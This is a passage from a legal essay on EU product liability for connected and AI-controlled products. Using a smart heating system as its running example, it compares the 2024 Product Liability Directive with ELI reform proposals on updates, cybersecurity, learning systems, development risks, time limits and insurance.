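| Both were defective, with A 30% and C 70% responsible | A or C | A €30,000, C €70,000 | A bears it all |
| The guest cannot prove a defect in any one part | Nobody | The guest | Does not arise |

The last column reflects Article 12's exception for small software firms. A manufacturer that integrates another firm's software can waive its recourse by contract if the software firm was a micro or small enterprise when it put the software on the market. Under the EU's general definition, a small enterprise has fewer than 50 staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €10 million. Partner and linked companies count towards these limits, so a large group cannot use a small subsidiary to qualify.

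The waiver gives C only limited protection because it doesn't affect the guest's claim. Article 15 rules out contract terms that limit what a firm owes the injured person. If both products were defective and the guest sues C alone, C must pay €100,000. C can ask A for €30,000, but A's promise not to pursue C does not oblige A to refund the other €70,000. C's final bill would therefore depend on which firm the guest sued. A careful small developer would also ask A for an indemnity, or buy insurance.

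### Where network liability would reach further

Network liability would help most in the case in the bottom row of the table. Suppose A rebuts the presumption against it and the remaining evidence points equally to B, C and D. A one-in-three chance is hard to call "likely", so the presumption for complex cases may not help against any of them. The European Law Institute notes that the Directive leaves alternative causation, where any of several causes could explain the harm, to national law. Germany's Civil Code can make several wrongdoers liable together when nobody can tell whose act caused the damage, but the guest may be unable to show that any of these firms did anything wrong.

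If lawmakers applied network liability to the heating system as a whole, the guest would only have to show that the system was unsafe and caused the injury. A designated firm or a fund would pay, and the firms could argue about the cause afterwards. This approach goes beyond the 3D-printing proposal, which starts from a single defective object, but it follows from the same concern about proof.

Network liability would also reach further in three more ordinary situations:

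- **Online marketplaces.** In the 3D-printing proposal, a platform is liable for what hobbyists sell through it. Under Article 8, a platform where consumers buy from traders is liable only if it leads buyers to believe that it or a trader under its control is the supplier, and then fails for a month to name a responsible firm in the EU or its own supplier.
- **Poor quality.** If the system merely heats the house badly, the homeowner has no claim under the Directive.
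- **Insolvency.** If every liable firm has gone bankrupt, Article 8 allows member states to compensate the victim through a special scheme, preferably without public money. This closely resembles the insurance fund, but states do not have to create one.

For claims in negligence, the guest must rely on ordinary national law, since the Commission has withdrawn the AI Liability Directive.

De Boiscuille (2026), in *New product liability in the Age of AI*, calls the reform a "conservative modernisation" that brings AI within product liability but is only partly adapted to the evidentiary and economic realities of the digital age. The Directive's correlation table supports that label, since it shows that joint and several liability and the rule on third parties come from the 1985 Directive, while the rules on disclosure and presumptions are new. These new rules should make a real difference to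 a guest who suspects one firm but lacks the logs to prove it, though they do much less for one who can't say which firm to suspect.

### The case for the traditional rules

Richard Epstein, an American law professor, thinks even less needs to change. In *Liability Rules in the Internet of Things*, he argues that the regulation of future risks has to vary with the technology, but liability for harm that has already happened does not. Between strangers, he thinks the law should look at outcomes and ignore how careful anyone was. He compares this to baseball, where an umpire decides whether a ball landed fair or foul without asking how hard the batter tried. If both sides broke the rules, a court can split the loss equally or according to each side's responsibility.

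Epstein would leave the allocation of risk largely to contract where the parties have chosen to deal with each other. Firms in a complicated chain of distribution can arrange indemnities, contributions and insurance among themselves. They know their own products and costs, and a legislature that fixed the shares in advance would often get them wrong. His reason for strict product liability also counts against network liability, because he would impose strict liability on a party with enough control over a product's preparation and inspection to make it safe, and D has no such control over C's model.

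This is a good argument about A and C if they have a contract. It is weaker for B and C, which may have no dealings because the homeowner brought their products together. The guest took no part in these arrangements either. Under the American rules that Epstein describes, a homeowner need only repair hidden dangers he knows about or warn guests of them, so he would owe the guest nothing if he didn't know about the danger. The guest would have to pursue the manufacturers, and would again need to find out which product failed.

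Epstein's rules for strangers assume that someone can find out who broke them. His main examples are road accidents, in which the positions and movements of the cars usually show this. He also mentions the pedestrian killed by an Uber test car in Arizona, and attributes her death to both machine failure and an inattentive backup driver. But one company ran that test, so an injured person would have had an obvious defendant. The boiler has four makers and suppliers, and a court would need their logs to apply even a strict rule about outcomes.

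Epstein also wants courts to let parties contract out of the standard rules, and blames past crises in product liability and medical malpractice on judges who refused. Under Article 15, firms cannot contract out of their liability to any injured person. This disagreement is about whether a consumer who accepts a firm's terms has made a real choice about risk, so better logs would not settle it. The need ethic is based on the view that most consumers have not made such a choice.

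## Updates, security flaws and learning after sale

Under the 1985 Directive, a court judges a product by the safety that people were entitled to expect when the producer put it into circulation, which roughly means released it for sale. This date makes sense for a kettle, because the producer can test it before release but can't change it afterwards, and a fault that appears three years later may come from wear or a clumsy repair. The date also protects producers from hindsight, because a car does not become defective when its maker brings out a safer model.

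The same date works badly for a heating system whose control software changes every month. The firm that updates the software can make a safe system dangerous long after the sale, or repair a weakness that nobody had noticed when the system was sold.

### The millennium bug

Howells wrote about software defects with delayed effects long before the IoT. Many older programs stored only the last two digits of the year, and nobody could be sure how they would behave when 1999 became 2000. In *The Millennium Bug and Product Liability*, Howells (1999) considered the claims people might have if a product, such as medical equipment, failed and injured them.

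The millennium bug would cause harm on 1 January 2000, so the 1985 Directive's ten-year limit ruled out claims for products supplied before 1 January 1990. For newer products, Howells thought a claim would almost certainly succeed. Producers might argue that two-digit dates had saved expensive memory, and that they had expected the products to be obsolete by 2000. Howells answered that a product without the bug was just as useful, and that consumers would probably not have accepted the danger if asked.

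Producers could not rely on the development risks defence either. Howells described the stages by which knowledge of a risk spreads: someone discovers it, publishes it, persuades a minority of experts and eventually convinces most of them. A negligence claim succeeds only at the last stage, when experts generally recognise the risk. Howells argued that under the Directive a producer loses the defence once the discovery has circulated in an accessible form, even if most experts still reject it. He based this on a 1997 judgment of the Court of Justice about the UK's version of the defence. The technical literature was already discussing the millennium bug by 1990, so the defence would fail. But he suspected that the difference from negligence might be "more theoretical than real", since courts would probably demand a good deal of care anyway.

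The millennium bug was in the product from the day of sale, so the 1985 rules could deal with it as long as the ten-year limit had not expired. They are much harder to apply to a bug introduced by an update.

### Twigg-Flesner's ten principles

Twigg-Flesner addressed products that change after sale in the European Law Institute's *Guiding Principles for Updating the Product Liability Directive for the Digital Age*, which the ELI's Council approved in January 2021. A year later, *Response of the European Law Institute to the Public Consultation*, which he wrote with Koch, Borghetti and four others, restated and developed his proposals.

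The first three of the ten principles set general aims. Victims should keep a clear and simple route to compensation, the law should balance their protection with innovation, and it should fit with the rules on product safety and consumer sales. Principle 4 extends the definition of a product to goods with digital elements, digital content and certain digital services. Principle 5 extends liability to more firms. The paper also proposes changes to the rules on defects, damage, proof and defences, including compensation for lost data.

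Principle 6 would adapt the definition of defect to software, which needs regular updates to fix bugs and close security holes. Koch and colleagues also doubted the rule that a better later product does not make an earlier one defective. That rule is hard to justify if the better version is an update the producer could have sent to the same device.

Principle 8 deals with proof. Koch and colleagues report Twigg-Flesner's argument that it should be enough for someone injured by an IoT system to prove that the combination was defective, without identifying the faulty part, provided that contracts link the producers. To decide which products belong together, he borrowed the idea of a "commercial and technological unit" from a 2019 expert report for the Commission. A court would consider whether the firms market the parts together, how far the parts depend on each other technically, and how specific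 or exclusive the combination is. Every firm that contributed to the unit could then owe the full compensation.

Of these reform proposals, this one comes closest to network liability. It would help the guest in the heating example if the boiler maker and the control service sold their products as a package, but it would not cover a thermostat that the homeowner had chosen separately. The 2024 Directive does not include this proposal.

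Two later texts from the European Law Institute (ELI) turned the principles into detailed rules and comments. Twigg-Flesner was on the team that wrote the *ELI Draft of a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2022), and Howells was an adviser but not an author. The same team, without Twigg-Flesner, wrote the *ELI Feedback on the EC Proposal for a Revised Product Liability Directive* (2023).

### A faulty update

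Suppose a thermostat is safe when it goes on sale, but an update makes it misread temperatures and someone is hurt. Under the 1985 Directive, the producer has a defence if the defect probably arose after the producer put the thermostat into circulation. The victim could reply that the update was itself a defective product, but the Directive left it unclear whether downloaded software counts as a product.

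Koch and colleagues proposed narrowing the defence so that a producer that supplies updates would have to show that the defect was absent both at the original release and at the most recent update. The victim would not have to find out which version contained the flaw. The 2022 draft kept this solution but limited it to "authorised" updates, which come from the producer or have its consent. If someone else issues an update without that consent, the European Law Institute would treat the update as a separate product and that person as its producer, and the thermostat's maker would not be liable for it.

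The 2024 Directive reaches a similar result through the concept of manufacturer's control. Article 11 keeps the defence for defects that arise after sale, but removes it if the defect comes from software, an update or a related service within the manufacturer's control. The recitals give the example of a smart television advertised with a video app that the buyer must download from another firm's website. If a defect in the app causes damage, the television maker is liable alongside the app's maker, even if the defect arose after the television went on sale.

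Article 7 also changes the definition of defect. A court considers the moment of release or, if the manufacturer kept control after that, the moment its control ended. Wagner (2024), in *Next Generation EU Product Liability*, sees this as softening the old Directive's strict focus on the product as first marketed.

### A missing security update

A manufacturer can also cause harm by doing nothing. For example, researchers might find a security flaw in the thermostat's software four years after the sale, and the manufacturer might never fix it. If the thermostat met the standards of its day, the 1985 Directive gives the victim little help, and a claim may have to rely on negligence.

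The 2022 draft would take the defence away from a producer that failed to supply an update required by EU or national safety law. A separate chapter covered firms that break their safety duties, such as the duty to monitor products after sale and correct dangerous ones. Because the firm would have the records, it would have to prove that it had complied, though it could avoid liability if an obstacle beyond its control had prevented compliance. The chapter also covered purely financial loss. If a security flaw let thieves steal virtual currency, the owner could claim, provided that the broken duty was meant to prevent such thefts.

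The EU legislature left out that chapter but broadened the limit on the defence. Under the 2024 Directive, a manufacturer cannot rely on the late appearance of a defect if the defect is the lack of an update needed to maintain safety and supplying that update was within its control. The victim does not have to show that another law required the update.

According to its recitals, the Directive does not itself impose any obligation to provide updates, so a homeowner cannot use it to demand a patch. Such duties come from other laws, including the EU's Cyber Resilience Act, which sets security requirements for products with digital elements. The Directive makes the manufacturer pay only if the missing update leads to an injury or other damage that the Directive covers.

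A manufacturer that stops updating an old model still has control over it, because the ability to supply updates counts as control. It is less clear whether the manufacturer still has control if it has shut down its update servers or sold the product line.

If the owner does not install an update the manufacturer supplied, the manufacturer's liability depends on when the defect arose and who was hurt. According to the recitals, the manufacturer should not be liable for a missing update if it could not control installation, for example because the owner ignored the update. This would protect the maker of a thermostat that was safe at first and became unsafe only because attackers developed new methods.

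If the thermostat was defective from the start, the manufacturer can no longer avoid liability this way. It can still ask the court to reduce or refuse compensation to an owner who carelessly ignored the update. It cannot do so against an injured guest, because the guest did nothing wrong and the owner's carelessness counts as a third party's omission. Manufacturers therefore have a good reason to install security updates automatically, although this increases the risk of spreading a faulty one.

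### A hacker exploits a weakness

If a hacker breaks into the heating system and switches off a temperature limit, the hacker is to blame but usually cannot be found or cannot pay. Under the 1985 Directive, the hacker's part in the damage did not reduce the producer's liability. However, the victim had to prove that weak security was a defect, and the Directive did not mention security.

The ELI's 2022 draft would have expressly required a court to consider whether a product had appropriate features to protect it against outside influences, including malicious people, if an attack could affect its safety. The 2024 Directive includes safety-relevant cybersecurity requirements among the factors that determine whether a product is defective.

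A successful attack does not prove that a product is defective. A boiler that anyone can control with the password "1234" is plainly less safe than the public is entitled to expect, but one that a foreign intelligence service took a year to break into is not. Most real attacks fall between these extremes, so courts will need expert evidence about what protection was normal and affordable for that kind of product.

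The European Law Institute's 2023 feedback pointed out a possible loophole in the Commission's proposal, which stated only that a third party's act would not "reduce" the manufacturer's liability. A manufacturer might argue that a hacker's contribution was so great that it excluded liability altogether. The final text closes this gap by providing that liability is neither reduced nor disallowed.

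Many attacks injure nobody but expose private information. The 2022 draft would have compensated victims for leaked data, whereas the 2024 Directive covers only destroyed or corrupted data. The 2023 feedback criticised this omission. EU data protection law lets people claim against an organisation that controls or processes their data, but that does not help if a hacker takes photographs straight from someone's device.

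### An AI system that learns unsafe behaviour

Now suppose that, without any update or attack on the system, the AI control service learns from the residents' habit of turning up the heat and gradually starts running the boiler at dangerous temperatures.

Under the 1985 Directive, the producer could argue that this behaviour did not exist when the product was released. The victim could answer that the product was already able to learn it, so the original design was defective. The Directive gives no clear guidance on which argument should win.

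The 2022 draft favours the victim. It requires courts to consider a product's "evolving, learning and predictive functionalities", and under the comments a product is defective if its design allowed it to acquire dangerous properties later. Taken literally, this would make almost any learning system defective as soon as it had learned something harmful. A more workable reading would require the designer to set limits on learning suited to the danger. A control service could learn what time residents get up, for example, but have a fixed maximum temperature.

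Under the 2024 Directive, a product's ability to learn after sale is also a factor in deciding whether it is defective. According to the recitals, the public can expect manufacturers to design algorithms that prevent hazardous behaviour, and a manufacturer that designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable if that behaviour causes harm. The producer's argument about timing is therefore unlikely to succeed while the producer still controls the software.

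Bad data from outside is a harder case. If a weather service reports minus 30 degrees on a mild evening, the control software may overheat the house while working as its developer intended. Twigg-Flesner's 2021 paper proposed that the victim should not have to rule out such causes. The producer would have a new defence if it proved both that outside data had caused the damage and, as Koch and colleagues put it, that nobody could reasonably expect the product to filter out or overcome the bad data. Neither the ELI's 2022 draft nor the 2024 Directive includes this defence, but a court can still consider the same facts when deciding whether the software was defective.

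### Unknown risks

Under the development risks defence, a manufacturer may accept that its system was defective but argue that nobody could have known. Howells wanted to abolish this defence for all products. He thought courts could protect useful innovations through the definition of defect, where they can weigh more than the state of scientific knowledge.

The European Law Institute's texts express doubts about the defence but do not insist on abolishing it. The Advocate General in the 1997 case argued that a producer could not be expected to know of research published only in Chinese in a local journal. In its 2023 feedback, the Institute replied that such a paper is now likely to be online, where software can translate it. Because more knowledge is accessible, fewer defects should count as undiscoverable. But manufacturers also have far more material to search, and the Institute wanted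 the law to specify what they have to show.

Under the 2022 draft, the court would look at what was knowable when the producer released the product or its last authorised update. That date matters as much as the amount of knowledge expected of the producer. The rule could reward neglect, because a producer that stopped issuing updates would not be expected to know about later discoveries. Separate liability for breaching safety duties would apply to some of these producers, but only if they had a duty to act.

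The 2024 Directive avoids this problem by referring to the whole period of the manufacturer's control, though its wording is awkward. The defence applies if the defect was undiscoverable when the product went on sale "or" during the period of control. The 2023 feedback warned that similar wording in the Commission's proposal seemed to let courts choose between the two. If a court chose the date of sale, a manufacturer could ignore a danger that researchers discovered a year later. The recitals mention only the period of control, which supports the stricter reading.

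In a case about an AI system, the parties will probably argue about how precisely someone has to foresee a danger. A developer may say that no one could have predicted how the system would respond to an unusual household. The victim can answer that the developer knew the system might learn unsafe behaviour and could have tested for it. If courts required knowledge of the exact failure, the defence would cover a large share of accidents involving learning systems.

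The Commission's proposal would have made the development risk defence compulsory in every member state. According to the 2023 feedback, Finland, France, Luxembourg and Spain would have had to introduce it or extend it to all products. Article 18 of the final Directive lets states keep existing rules that exclude the defence if they notify the Commission by 9 December 2026. They can also adopt new exclusions, but only for specific categories of products, and these must be proportionate and serve a public interest. If Finland keeps its rule and Austria keeps the defence, a claim over the same unforeseeable failure could succeed in Finland but fail in Austria.

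### Ten years after the sale

Howells's point about the ten-year limit remains relevant because of a similar bug. Some computer systems count time in seconds in a format that runs out on 19 January 2038. If a boiler controller with this flaw goes on sale in 2027 and burns someone on that date, the victim will be too late to claim under the 2024 Directive, which keeps the general ten-year limit. The Directive allows 25 years if the injury itself is slow to appear, as with some diseases, but a burn appears at once, and a hidden defect does not extend the limit.

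The 2022 draft would have allowed the claim. It set no final deadline for claims over death or personal injury, although victims would have had to act within three years of learning the relevant facts. For other damage, the ten-year period would have restarted with each authorised update, or on the date when the producer should have supplied a legally required one. The European Law Institute acknowledged that this would extend liability, but noted that claims become harder to prove over time.

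Under the 2024 Directive, an ordinary update does not restart the period. Only a substantial modification does, though under the recitals this can include a software update or an AI system's continued learning. How much an update changed the product will therefore matter greatly to the parties to a late claim.

### Can insurers price the risk?

Insurers object that liability for cyber risks is hard to price. They can use years of claims to estimate how often kettles fail, but attackers change their methods, and one flaw can affect every copy of a product on the same day.

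Suppose, for example, that an insurer covers a thermostat maker against unrelated faults that injure about ten people a year, at €100,000 per person. The expected cost is €1 million a year, and the actual cost will seldom be more than double that. If the risk is instead a 1% chance each year that a single attack injures 1,000 people, the expected cost is still €1 million a year, but a year with an attack costs €100 million. The insurer has to hold much more capital, and it has little evidence that the true chance is 1% rather than 3%.

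The ELI's 2022 draft partly addresses this by letting member states cap a firm's total liability for identical products with the same defect. The 1985 Directive also allowed such caps, provided they were at least 70 million ECU, the forerunner of the euro. With a cap of €70 million, the insurer in the example would know its maximum loss, but each of the 1,000 victims would receive only €70,000. The comments cast doubt on the need for caps, since only Germany and Spain had introduced them and insurers elsewhere seemed to manage without them.

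That experience is reassuring about ordinary products, including defects that affect a whole production run. It is less informative about attacks that could hit several manufacturers at once through software they share. The EU legislature nevertheless decided against caps, and the 2024 Directive forbids national laws that limit what a firm owes the injured person. Insurers can still limit how much cover they sell and charge more to firms that are slow to fix security holes. A manufacturer must itself pay any compensation above its cover, and if it goes bankrupt, the victims may not receive the rest.
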